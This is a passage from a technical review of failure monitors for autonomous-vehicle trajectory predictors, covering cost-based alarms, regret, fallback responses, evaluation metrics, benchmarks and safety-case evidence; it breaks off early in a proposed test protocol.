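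A single harmful outcome doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong. In the left turn, the oncoming car may accelerate even if 3% was the correct probability that it would.

### Comparing expected and actual costs

A monitor can allow for such chances by checking whether the actual cost was high compared with the costs the forecast implied. Farid, Veer and colleagues, in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, presented this method in 2022. It has four steps:

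1. The predictor samples $M$ possible futures for each road user, which many planners need anyway.
2. The planner's cost function converts each future into a predicted cost at every step.
3. As the vehicle drives, the monitor calculates the actual cost from the observed positions.
4. It raises an alarm if no more than $n$ of the $M$ predicted costs are higher than the actual cost.

The aim is to detect costs in the top fraction $p$ of the predicted distribution. The number of samples in that top fraction follows a binomial distribution, which gives a bound on false alarms:

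$$P(\text{false alarm})\le\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}$$

The bound on misses is one minus this sum. With $p=5\%$ and 59 samples, a monitor that raises an alarm only when the actual cost exceeds all 59 samples has a false-alarm bound just below 5%, but its bound on misses is 95%. If it allows up to six samples to exceed the actual cost, the bound on misses falls to 2.7% and the bound on false alarms rises to 97.3%. Designers can get a useful guarantee on only one kind of error.

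The guarantee covers only the error from using a limited number of samples to locate the top 5% of the predictor's own cost distribution. It does not limit the chance of missing a dangerous situation.

Farid and colleagues tested the monitor on 260 nuPlan scenarios, with Trajectron++ as the predictor. They inspected plots of 2,568 forecasts and labelled 3.5% of them as harmful errors. The table shows each monitor at its best threshold.

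| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues' cost comparison | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Partial test for a shift in costs | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Uniform test for a shift in costs | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Worst-case reachable set | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood of the observed movement | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

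The last row is essentially a surprise monitor, so taking the plan into account made a large difference. But time to collision, which uses no learned forecast, reached 0.864. Much of the improvement therefore comes simply from measuring danger. Because harmful errors were rare, about seven in ten of the best monitor's alarms would have been false.

When Farid and colleagues set the threshold from the formula instead, the version meant to miss at most 5% missed 13.9%. They think the main cause was the choice of $p$, because the human labels matched the top 35% of predicted costs better than the top 5%. In a separate test on 3,890 forecasts from human driving without collisions, the likelihood monitor flagged 58.5% and the cost comparison flagged 5.4% to 6.4%.

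### How much better the planner could have done

*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) measures harm directly, as what decision theory calls regret. Regret and Farid and colleagues' cost comparison give different results in two cases. If a wrong forecast makes the vehicle wait for a car that never comes, the regret is positive, but the actual cost may be no higher than expected, so the cost comparison raises no alarm. If another driver causes a collision that no available path could have avoided, the cost comparison raises an alarm even though the regret is zero.

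Raw regret is hard to compare between scenes. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations, a vehicle collided because it expected a stopped truck to move off, and the regret was 11.4. In another, a vehicle swerved aggressively to avoid nearby traffic, and the regret was 11.7. They therefore convert the reward $R$ of each candidate path into a probability, given what the others did:

$$P(\pi)=\frac{e^{R(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'}e^{R(\pi')}}$$

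Generalised regret is the highest probability minus the probability of the chosen path. It was higher for the collision (0.56) than for the swerve (0.34), which is the more sensible order.

However, the score depends on the list of candidate paths. With rewards equal to minus the costs, passing the cyclist too closely has a generalised regret of 0.91 if the only alternative is waiting. If the list contains nine nearly identical ways of waiting, they split the probability between them, and the score for the same mistake falls to about 0.1.

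Nakamura and colleagues ran 96 simulated 20-second scenarios and selected the 20 with the highest scores under each measure. Only 35% of the scenarios selected by average displacement error were also selected by the regret measures. One scene ranked high on displacement error because the predictor kept forecasting that a distant vehicle would change lanes. The two versions of regret agreed on 95% of their selections, so the conversion to probabilities had little effect on which scenarios were selected.

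Farid and colleagues' monitor flagged all 96 scenarios. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the simulated drivers behaved so differently from those in the training data that predicted costs no longer matched actual costs. A monitor that depends on the predictor's distribution may therefore be least informative when the predictor fails everywhere.

High-regret scenes were useful for retraining. The table shows the collision cost in held-out high-regret scenes after retraining the predictor on different data.

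| Retraining data | Collision cost |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8 |
| 20 lowest-regret scenarios | 7.5 |
| 20 random scenarios | 7.2 |
| 20 highest-regret scenarios | 3.8 |
| All 76 available scenarios | 1.2 |

Only three held-out scenes were of this kind, so the result is promising but not firm. Regret is also mainly a tool for analysing past drives, because calculating it requires knowing the outcome. The calculation assumes that other people would have done the same thing whichever path the vehicle had taken.

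### The planner's blind spots

Both methods use the planner's own cost to determine whether a wrong forecast matters, so errors in that cost also affect the monitor. If the cost function has no penalty for passing a stopped school bus, the expected and actual costs are both low and the monitor raises no alarm. It also raises no alarm if perception misses a cyclist, because the actual cost is calculated from the same perception system's output. Nakamura and colleagues explicitly assume that the planner is optimal for its reward function. Farid and colleagues' cost combines safety with comfort and progress, so a smoother ride could hide a somewhat greater risk of collision.

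One remedy is to monitor a separate measure of safety, such as the distance to the nearest road user or the time until two paths cross. In the left turn, the planner requires a margin of 1.0 second. One second after the vehicle sets off, the accelerating car is only 1 metre ahead of its forecast, but it is 59 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 17 metres per second. At that speed it would arrive in 3.47 seconds, and the turning vehicle needs another 2.5 seconds to clear the lane, which leaves a margin of 0.97 seconds. A monitor that measures the car's speed accurately could already raise an alarm.

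Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, forecast the safety measure itself. For a lane-keeping car, the measure is its distance from the lane centre minus 5 metres, so a value of zero or more is a violation. A forecasting network receives recent values of the measure, the steering angles from the car's own neural network, and conditions such as the weather. It predicts a probability distribution of the measure for the next three seconds, and the monitor uses the more dangerous upper tail of that distribution instead of its average.

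Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks on 175 short episodes of simulated driving, about 51 minutes in total, and on a much larger set of simulations of a taxiing aircraft. The Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted imminent violations most accurately in both. The driving task involved staying on a track, not reacting to other road users, and the test data came from the later parts of the same episodes as the training data. The experiment therefore shows that a safety measure can be forecast, but it doesn't test how accurate the forecasts are in unfamiliar traffic.

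A separate measure also raises alarms that are irrelevant to the plan. On the human driving data, time to collision flagged 17.4% of forecasts, about three times as many as the cost comparison. Farid and colleagues also tried raising an alarm whenever any of four monitors did, including the worst-case reachable set. Misses fell to 8.7%, from 13.9% for the cost comparison when it was set to limit misses, but false alarms rose from 4.2% to 15.2%. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if the response is mild, such as slowing down.

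### Checking that the fallback is better

An alarm is useful only if the fallback is better than the current plan. CARPAL, a driver-assistance system from Huang, McGill and colleagues (2020), in *CARPAL*, compares the two directly. It forecasts the paths a human driver may take and estimates the mean and variance of their utility, which rewards distance from obstacles and closeness to the driver's intentions. It makes the same estimates for a backup planner. There are three possible decisions:

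- If the driver's average utility is at least as high as the backup planner's, CARPAL does nothing.
- If the backup planner's average is higher and both variances are low, CARPAL takes control.
- If the backup planner's average is higher but either variance is high, CARPAL only warns the driver.

Uncertainty here is a reason not to intervene, because the backup planner can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues imitated the backup planner's errors in training by adding and removing obstacles and moving the goal. A driverless car has no driver to warn, so its designers need a milder response for the third case, such as slowing down.

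The researchers trained and tested CARPAL on 30 hours of city driving. Because the recordings contained no risky events, they altered 10% of the test set by lengthening the car's path by 20% or inserting artificial obstacles. CARPAL balanced hits and false alarms better than a baseline that assumed constant speed and another that considered only forecast accuracy. It improved utility in the risky scenarios by 35.6% on average, but the researchers defined the utility function themselves, and no intervention changed how a real car drove.

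### The time and assumptions behind each response

Every fallback takes time and replaces the failed assumption with a new one. The times below are for a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second. The times for margins, speed and stopping are calculated from the stated speeds and braking rates.

| Response | Time needed | New assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Wider margins | 5 seconds to add 10 metres to a gap by driving 2 m/s slower | Nobody fills the gap |
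| Lower speed | 2.5 seconds to slow to 10 m/s at 2 m/s² | Drivers behind slow down too |
| Conservative backup planner | Perhaps 0.1 seconds to choose a path, plus the manoeuvre | A safe path exists and perception is right |
| Stop in the lane | 3.8 seconds and 28 metres at 4 m/s² | The lane is a safe place to stop |
| Remote help | 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for the signals, plus the person's thinking time | The network works, someone is free and their advice is right |
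| Human driver in the car | At least 3 seconds | The person is paying attention |

Sharifi and colleagues use three seconds as the minimum reaction time for a human driver in a car at 30 mph, which travels 40 metres in that time.

Braking hard to a stop can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second and another car follows 15 metres behind at the same speed. The other driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the car behind stops just under 2 metres short of it. If the vehicle brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car behind hits it at about 12 metres per second.

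In the left turn, the correct response changes from stopping to finishing the turn within a second. Suppose the oncoming lane begins 4 metres ahead of the waiting vehicle. One second after setting off, the vehicle has moved 1.2 metres and can stop before the lane. After two seconds, it has moved 4.8 metres and is in the lane. Stopping would then leave it in front of the oncoming car, while finishing the turn would clear the lane with half a second to spare.

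A whole fleet can also stop at once. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that many robotaxis stood still in the middle of busy streets during the San Francisco power cut. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that those malfunctions and traffic jams on 4 July prompted public scrutiny of the city's self-driving cars. That month, Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* that proposed federal standards would require robotaxis not to block emergency responders.

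### What operators have disclosed about remote help

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) stated that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The agents don't watch vehicles continuously. They provide information when a vehicle sends a request, and the onboard system can use or reject their advice. The median delay was about 150 milliseconds each way for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

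That staffing level relies on vehicles rarely needing help at the same moment. If 10% of the fleet requested help at once and each request took a minute, the last vehicles would wait about four minutes for an agent. A citywide power cut could cause such a surge.

Waymo's remote agents advise the vehicle but don't drive it. In rare cases, some American staff could prompt a stopped vehicle to move out of the lane at 2 mph, though they had done this only in training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote staff can drive a vehicle at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a summary by Senator Edward J. Markey's office of answers from seven companies.

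Several of the companies said that their vehicles would move to a "minimal risk condition", typically at the side of the road, if the connection failed. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, similarly said that its truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody responds (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). These answers assume that the vehicle can find a safe place without help, which is doubtful if it asked for help because it had misunderstood the scene.

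The companies also said that the onboard system would ignore dangerous advice. But the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A vehicle that requests help because its model of the scene is unreliable may have only that same model to check the advice against.

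None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles receive remote help. That figure would be the nearest public equivalent to an alarm rate. Without it, outsiders can't estimate how often the vehicles' own checks flag a situation as too difficult.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Let $P$ be the probability that the current forecast will lead to harm. A missed failure costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a needless fallback costs $C_{\text{false}}$. If a correct fallback prevents all the harm at no cost, continuing has an expected cost of $P\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and falling back costs $(1-P)\,C_{\text{false}}$. The vehicle should therefore fall back when

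$$P>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed failure is 1,000 times as bad as a needless slowdown, the vehicle should slow down when the probability of a harmful failure exceeds about 0.1%. The rarer harmful failures are, the more evidence it takes to reach that threshold. If one forecast in 10,000 is harmful, the observations must be about ten times as probable under a harmful failure as under ordinary driving, and if one in a million is harmful, about 1,000 times as probable.

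$C_{\text{miss}}$ accounts for each road user's relevance. It is zero for the car behind the barrier, so no error in predicting that car justifies a fallback. Weak evidence of a wrong forecast is enough to justify one for the cyclist, because $C_{\text{miss}}$ is high.

Real fallbacks carry a penalty even when the alarm is correct, and they don't always work. Suppose slowing down has a penalty of 1 and prevents half the harm, while stopping has a penalty of 50 and prevents 90%.

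| Response | Expected cost | Best when $P$ is |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | $1000P$ | Below 0.2% |
| Slow down | $1+500P$ | 0.2% to 12% |
| Stop | $50+100P$ | Above 12% |

The vehicle should slow down on weak evidence and stop only on much stronger evidence. On a motorway, where stopping might carry a penalty of 500, slowing down would be better than stopping at every value of $P$.

These thresholds require a calibrated probability, but most monitors output something else, such as a surprise score or the variance of an ensemble. Designers need recorded examples of harmful failures to convert these outputs into calibrated probabilities, and such examples are rare.

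### Preventing rapid switching

If $P$ hovers around a threshold, the vehicle may repeatedly slow down and speed up, which is uncomfortable for passengers and confusing for drivers behind. Hysteresis prevents this by using a higher threshold to start a fallback than to end it. Designers often also set a minimum duration for the fallback.

Suppose the readings, taken once a second, are 0.15%, 0.25%, 0.18%, 0.22%, 0.12%, 0.04%, 0.03% and 0.04%. With a single threshold of 0.2%, the vehicle slows at the second reading, resumes at the third, slows at the fourth and resumes at the fifth. If it resumes only after three readings in a row below 0.05%, it slows at the second reading and resumes at the eighth, which adds four seconds of slow driving.

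Hysteresis doesn't help if the fallback lowers the monitor's score even when the forecasts are still bad. Once a vehicle has stopped, the planner's cost may depend very little on what other road users do, so even bad forecasts get a low score. The vehicle then sets off and the alarm returns. To break this loop, the planner can score the forecasts against the vehicle's next planned path, and keep the vehicle stopped until they have been accurate enough for that path.

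## How monitors are evaluated and what the tests show

Slowing down after an alarm makes a vehicle safer only if the alarm was right and came early enough. A valid test of a monitor therefore has to show that alarms follow real failures of an assumption, that they arrive in time for a useful response, that they are rare in ordinary driving, and that the vehicle drives better with the monitor than without it. No common measure covers all four requirements.

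| Measure | Follows a real failure? | In time? | Rare otherwise? | Better drive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | If the labels are right | No | Only as a ranking | No |
| False-alarm rate at 95% detection | If the labels are right | No | Yes, per scene | No |
| Precision (the share of alarms that are correct) | If the labels are right | No | If shifts are as rare in the test as on the road | No |
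| Delay at a fixed mean time to false alarm | If the labels are right | In part | Yes, per hour | No |
| Collisions with and without the monitor | No | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes |

### Rare shifts and frequent false alarms

On motorway recordings, the best monitor in Guo and Su's 2026 comparison wrongly flagged 24% of ordinary cases when set to detect 95% of shifted ones. If 100 of 100,000 scenes were shifted, the monitor would correctly flag 95 of them and wrongly flag 23,976 of the rest, or about 250 false alarms for each correct one.

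If $\pi$ is the share of shifted scenes, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}}=\frac{f\,(1-\pi)}{h\,\pi}$$

In dense city traffic, where the same monitor's false-alarm rate is 39%, the ratio of false to true alarms rises to 410. If one scene in 100 is shifted, the motorway ratio falls to 25. For half the alarms to be correct when one scene in 1,000 is shifted, the false-alarm rate would have to be just under 0.1%. At that same frequency of shifted scenes, requiring two such monitors to agree would still leave 64 false alarms for each true one on the motorway, even if their errors were independent.

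Whether 250 false alarms are too many depends on the fallback. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and calculating this ratio for a real vehicle requires knowing how often shifts occur on its roads.

Guo and Su's 2025 paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which, unlike AUROC, depends on how rare shifts are. AUPR is roughly the precision (the share of alarms that are correct) averaged over all hit rates. With the predictor GRIP++, Mode-Aware CUSUM had an AUROC of 0.93 but an AUPR of only 0.11, so on average about one alarm in nine was correct. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUPR equal to the share of shifted cases. A baseline with near-random AUROC had an AUPR of 0.008 in this test, which suggests that about 1% of the test cases were shifted. On roads where shifts are rarer than that, the AUPR would be lower.

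AUROC can change little even when a monitor improves a lot. In the same results, Mode-Aware CUSUM doubled the AUPR of ordinary CUSUM from 0.053 but raised the AUROC by only 0.06, from 0.87.

Two monitors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in usefulness. In this invented comparison, the base rate is again one shifted scene in 1,000.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of shifted scenes | 80% score above every ordinary scene, and the rest look ordinary | All look like the top-scoring 20% of ordinary scenes |
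| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate at 95% detection | 75% | 19% |
| Best result on the road | Catches 80% of shifts with no false alarms | 200 false alarms for each true one |

Monitor A is clearly the better choice for a vehicle, even though the two monitors have the same AUROC and B has the lower false-alarm rate at 95% detection. A designer needs to know the detection rate at a false-alarm rate the vehicle can tolerate, and for most fallbacks that false-alarm rate is far below 19%.

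### Lead time

AUROC also ignores when an alarm comes. It uses one score per case, so delaying every score by five seconds would leave it unchanged. The simulator test in *Forecasting the Past* used the score from one second before each collision, which was possible only because the collision time was already known. On the road, a monitor produces a score at every step, and any of them can trigger a false alarm. At that simulator's five steps a second, a 20-second drive produces 100 scores. If each had an independent 1% chance of crossing the alarm threshold, 63% of uneventful drives of that length would contain at least one false alarm.

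Detection delay is a better measure, but it has to be compared with the time available. Useful lead time is

$$L=T_{\text{conflict}}-D-R$$

where $T_{\text{conflict}}$ is the time from the failure of the assumption to the conflict, $D$ is the detection delay and $R$ is the time the response takes. The delay $D$ must include the wait for forecast errors to become observable. Suppose that a vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second and the conflict comes six seconds after the assumption fails.

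| Detection delay | Response | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 s | Slow to 10 m/s (2.5 s) | 1.4 s |
| 2.1 s | Stop (3.8 s) | 0.1 s |
| 4.5 s | Slow to 10 m/s (2.5 s) | −1.0 s |
| 4.5 s | Stop (3.8 s) | −2.3 s |

The 2.1-second figure comes from the worked CUSUM example, in which errors are available immediately. The 4.5-second figure is the estimated delay of the fastest CUSUM on ApolloScape, including the forecast wait. A late alarm doesn't prevent the conflict, but it still has some value because braking for even one second lowers the impact speed.

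Average delays can be misleading. If a monitor detects half of all failures after one second and the other half after five, its average delay is three seconds. With the same six-second conflict and the milder response, the average lead time is positive, at half a second, but half of the alarms come too late. The share of harmful failures detected with a positive lead time is therefore more informative than the average.

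### Unfamiliar data and wrong forecasts

All the detection measures assume that the test's labels are the right ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that researchers often choose the wrong label. A monitor is meant to reject wrong predictions, but many tests measure whether it recognises data unlike the training set. In the paper's experiments on standard datasets, very good detection of unfamiliar data could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by how well they detected such data didn't identify the best one for detecting errors.

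A monitor can detect unfamiliar scenes perfectly and still miss most of a predictor's failures. Suppose 10% of scenes are unfamiliar, and the predictor fails on 20% of those and 5% of familiar ones. A monitor that flags only the unfamiliar scenes, and all of them, has an AUROC of 1 for detecting unfamiliar scenes. But it catches only 31% of the failures, because the other 69% happen in familiar scenes. Eighty percent of its alarms occur when the forecast is good.

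Labelling by prediction error only partly solves the problem, because many errors don't affect the plan. Farid and colleagues labelled harmful errors by hand. This fits the purpose better, but it is slow and the labels depend on who assigns them. Most test sets use labels that are easier to obtain.

| Source of test cases | What counts as shifted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed tracks | A track that an algorithm changed to raise the prediction error | An error-based monitor reads the very signal the algorithm raised |
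| Shifts | A city absent from the training data, or rain, sleet or snow | The forecast may still be good |
| Removed manoeuvres | A turn or speed that researchers deleted from the training data | The manoeuvres are common on real roads |
| SafeShift | A recorded scene with a high estimated risk | The result depends on how the researchers estimate risk |
| MAAD | An abnormal manoeuvre performed in a driving simulator | It covers only anomalies that someone thought of |
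| Simulated crashes | An episode that ends in a collision | A crash need not involve a false assumption |

### Perturbed tracks

The CUSUM and DC-MMD tests all create their shifts with a method that Zhang, Hu and colleagues used to attack trajectory predictors in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). The algorithm searches for small changes to a recorded track that maximize the prediction error. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) explains that an unlimited search would produce huge, easily detectable changes. The algorithm therefore scales each change down until the speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within bounds based on the original dataset. The prediction error still rose by around 150%.

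Guo and Su also limited each point's displacement to 1 metre in their 2026 tests. The shifts averaged half a metre and raised the average displacement error by 148%. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* changed only one point of each observed track. It reports an average increase of 149%, although the increases in its six results average about 93%.

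These tests are partly circular because the algorithm chooses changes that raise the prediction error, and the monitor raises an alarm when that same error rises. A high hit rate shows that the monitor can detect such a rise quickly, but not how often real hazards cause one. The tests also omit hazards that don't affect the error until it is too late, such as a driver who keeps a steady speed and then runs a red light.

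The comparison with other kinds of monitor is also uneven. Wiederer and colleagues designed their density score for a predictor's internal features, but the 2026 comparison applies it to prediction errors, as it does every other method, so the score's AUROC of 0.62 to 0.74 in that test is weak evidence of how well the original method works.

A smaller problem is that some monitors were given the distribution of the shifted errors in advance. Guo and Su (2025) fitted the post-change distribution to the perturbed errors, and most of their results assume that this distribution is known. When they withheld it, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.895, so the advantage was modest.

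Guo and Su answer the objection about realism by saying that the perturbations "model the observable effect of real hazards". They name sensor failures, emergency vehicles cutting in, snow-covered roads and unfamiliar pedestrian behaviour. The 2025 paper adds that the method provides an exact change point, whereas the start of natural drift is ambiguous. This is a strong argument for using perturbations to measure delay, because measuring an alarm's delay requires knowing when the change began.

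The argument about real hazards is weaker. A sensor fault could plausibly shift a measured position by half a metre, but a vehicle that cuts in moves sideways by about a lane width, which Guo and Su put at 3.5 metres. They chose the 1-metre limit to keep vehicles in their lanes. Snow affects many road users at once and lasts much longer than a single point of a track.

The limit could make the tests harder than real driving in one respect, because real hazards may cause larger errors that are easier to detect. The published hit rates could therefore be too high or too low. Researchers could find out by comparing the error sequences from perturbed tracks with those from recorded cut-ins and snowy drives. Until then, perturbations are best for comparing the delays of similar monitors on the same data.

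### Recorded and staged shifts

The Shifts dataset avoids the circularity because the changes in it are real. According to *Forecasting the Past*, it contains 388,406 training and 36,804 test sequences from six places in Russia, Israel and the United States. Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv are the cities absent from the training data. Each sequence has five seconds of history and five seconds of future to forecast.

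However, a driver following a straight road in light rain may behave exactly as on a dry day. Shifts labels that scene as shifted, so a monitor that correctly raises no alarm gets a worse score. Suppose only 30% of the shifted scenes differ in a way that affects driving. A monitor that scored all of those above every ordinary scene, and scored the rest like ordinary scenes, would have an AUROC of 0.65. The 0.71 that *Forecasting the Past* achieved on Shifts may therefore be a better result than it looks, and it isn't comparable with an AUROC of 0.93 on perturbed tracks. Conditions also don't change during a sequence, so the dataset can't be used to measure detection delay.

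Removing manoeuvres from the training data gives cleaner labels but less realistic shifts. For the speed test on Argoverse, *Forecasting the Past* set the limit at the median speed and removed every track that exceeded it, so at least half of ordinary driving counts as a shift. Training was unstable, so the monitor may also have been responding to a badly trained predictor.

SafeShift (Stoler et al., 2024) instead ranks real recordings by risk. It identifies near misses and scenes that could easily have become dangerous, then tests predictors on the riskier scenes. This is closer to what a planner needs because the test focuses on situations where a bad forecast could matter. But road users tend to be close together in risky scenes, so a monitor could score well just by measuring distance. Comparing the monitor with a simple measure such as time to collision would reveal this.

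MAAD, a dataset from an earlier paper by Wiederer and colleagues (2021), contains normal and abnormal manoeuvres from a driving simulator. In a simulator, researchers can stage behaviour that is too dangerous to wait for on a real road, but the staged data can't show how often such behaviour occurs. A monitor that detects every staged anomaly may also still miss one that nobody thought to stage, such as a pickup being towed backwards.

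### Replayed logs and closed-loop tests

Most of these tests replay recordings. Replay takes few resources and uses real traffic, but other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the vehicle now does. In the earlier example of a car following 15 metres behind, the driver reacts and stops in time when the vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If that driver had held a constant speed in a recording, the replayed car would run into the braking vehicle after 2.7 seconds. Replay can therefore measure hits, false alarms and delay, but it can't reliably show whether the response to an alarm helps.

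In closed-loop simulation, the other road users react, so the result depends on the model that controls them, which may have the same gaps as the predictor. Designers can reduce this risk by using a simulator built independently of the predictor and by adding simulated drivers who break the predictor's assumptions. Trials with real people avoid this problem, but they are small and can't safely include many near-collisions.

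The evidence that monitors prevent collisions comes from simulated encounters, such as those run by Contreras and colleagues, Nakamura and Bansal, and Tian and colleagues. The results are encouraging, but the researchers chose situations where the original forecast was likely to fail, and none of the tests measured the effect on collisions over a representative sample of driving. In both of their papers, Guo and Su leave the response to an alarm to future work, so faster detection has not yet been shown to make their vehicle safer.

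Showing a benefit on real roads takes a great deal of driving. If a monitor halves the number of crashes, researchers need about 50 crashes without it and 25 with it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, based on a standard approximation. Assuming, for illustration, one relevant crash per million miles without the monitor, they would need about 50 million miles with it and another 50 million without.

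Simulation needs far fewer cases because researchers can run each scenario twice, with and without the monitor. The comparison then uses only the scenarios whose outcomes differ. If the monitor prevents 12 collisions and causes two in 1,000 scenarios, a split at least that uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time if the monitor had no effect. The two new collisions also deserve attention because they may reveal a fallback that is dangerous in some situations.

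### Evidence from deployed vehicles

Developers can collect evidence more safely by running a monitor in shadow mode, where it records alarms without affecting the vehicle. This measures the false-alarm rate and the timing of alarms in real driving, but not the monitor's benefit, because the vehicle never responds to the alarms.

Such records can support a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence and a structured chain of arguments that a system is acceptably safe. They argue that the vehicle must keep checking whether it meets its safety requirements during operation and log any violation that would invalidate the case. A safety case must also specify what the developers will do about an alarm, beyond the vehicle's immediate response.

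UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. In the left turn, the claim could be that no more than 3% of oncoming drivers accelerate. At a rate of 3%, about nine drivers would accelerate in 300 turns, and 20 or more would do so only about once in 1,000 such sets of turns. If 20 do accelerate, the claim is probably false. Such an indicator is far too slow to protect one vehicle during one turn, but it can show a fleet's developers that an assumption no longer holds.

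ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by the limits of a system's intended functions, even when no component is faulty. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them, and it aims to make both the known and unknown hazardous groups acceptably small. A monitor's alarms can help by pointing developers to scenarios they had not considered. But an unknown hazardous scenario that causes no alarm stays unknown, so having few alarms is poor evidence that few such scenarios remain.

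Pooling all the evidence can hide a serious weakness. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose dividing a vehicle's operating conditions into situations, such as combinations of weather and lighting, and keeping separate evidence for each. If a component has succeeded $r$ times and failed $s$ times in a situation, its estimated success rate and the uncertainty of that estimate are

$$E=\frac{r+aW}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

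Here $a$ is the success rate assumed before any evidence, and $W$ sets how much evidence it takes to outweigh that assumption. Herd and colleagues used $a=0.5$ and $W=2$ for a network that detects objects in dashcam images. The table shows how often the network detected people.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
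| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure of 65% is much too high for fog at dawn or dusk, even though it looks precise. Only 22 people appeared in those conditions, so the true rate there could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 44%. The range may be even wider, because people in the same image share the same fog and so aren't independent cases.

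If the vehicle is unsure which situation it is in, CUBICS divides each observation between the possible situations. If a failure has an 80% probability of having occurred in rain, it counts as 0.8 failures for "rain" and 0.2 for "dry". Errors in recognising the situation matter most where evidence is scarce. When Herd and colleagues wrongly assigned clear-day results to the foggy situation, even small amounts visibly raised the estimated success rate in fog.

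The method would suit monitors well, since their false-alarm and miss rates probably differ between motorways, junctions and bad weather. But Herd and colleagues tested it on a single object detector and leave the combination of perception and planning to future work. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten two-valued conditions produce 1,024 situations, many of which a fleet would rarely encounter. CUBICS can keep evidence only for situations that someone has listed.

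Outsiders can't apply any of these methods to vehicles now in service. Recall filings describe failures that the companies had already found, and the companies don't disclose how often their vehicles receive remote help. Cruise's filing on unprotected left turns is more useful than most because it gives both the number of incidents and the number of turns. It reports one collision in 123,560 turns, which puts the collision rate below about one in 26,000 with 95% confidence.

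### How much driving a claim needs

A claimed false-alarm rate needs a minimum amount of ordinary driving behind it. If false alarms occur independently at a rate $r$, the chance of seeing none in $N$ hours is $e^{-rN}$. For 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

$$N\ge\frac{-\ln 0.05}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

Supporting a claim of at most one false alarm in 1,000 hours therefore requires 3,000 hours of testing without a false alarm. A monitor whose true rate is only slightly lower than the claimed rate would almost always fail this test, so designers may prefer a longer test that allows a few false alarms.

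| False alarms during the test | Hours needed to support one in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A fleet of 3,000 vehicles could collect 3,000 hours of driving in one hour, but all of it would come from the same season and time of day. Spreading the test over a year is therefore more important than collecting more hours.

Event-free driving provides no evidence about misses, because a monitor that was switched off would also complete 3,000 hours without a false alarm. To support a claimed miss rate, testers need real failures that the monitor could have missed. The last column assumes one harmful failure per 1,000 hours.

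| Claimed miss rate | Failures to catch without a miss | Driving needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 59,000 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3.0 million hours |

At an average of 20 miles per hour, 3 million hours is 60 million miles, nearly a third of all the driverless miles Waymo had recorded by August 2026. The developers must also find every failure without relying on the monitor's alarms, for example by calculating after each drive whether a different path would have been much better. Any failure this check overlooks makes the miss rate look lower than it is.

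### A test protocol

The following protocol is one way to combine these requirements, with the left turn as the example. Meeting its pass marks would show, with 95% confidence for each limit, that the monitor raises at most one false alarm in 1,000 hours and misses at most 5% of harmful failures.

1. State the assumption and the harmful failure before testing. Here the assumption is that the oncoming car accelerates by no more than 0.7 metres per second squared, and the harmful failure is a margin below 1.0 second.
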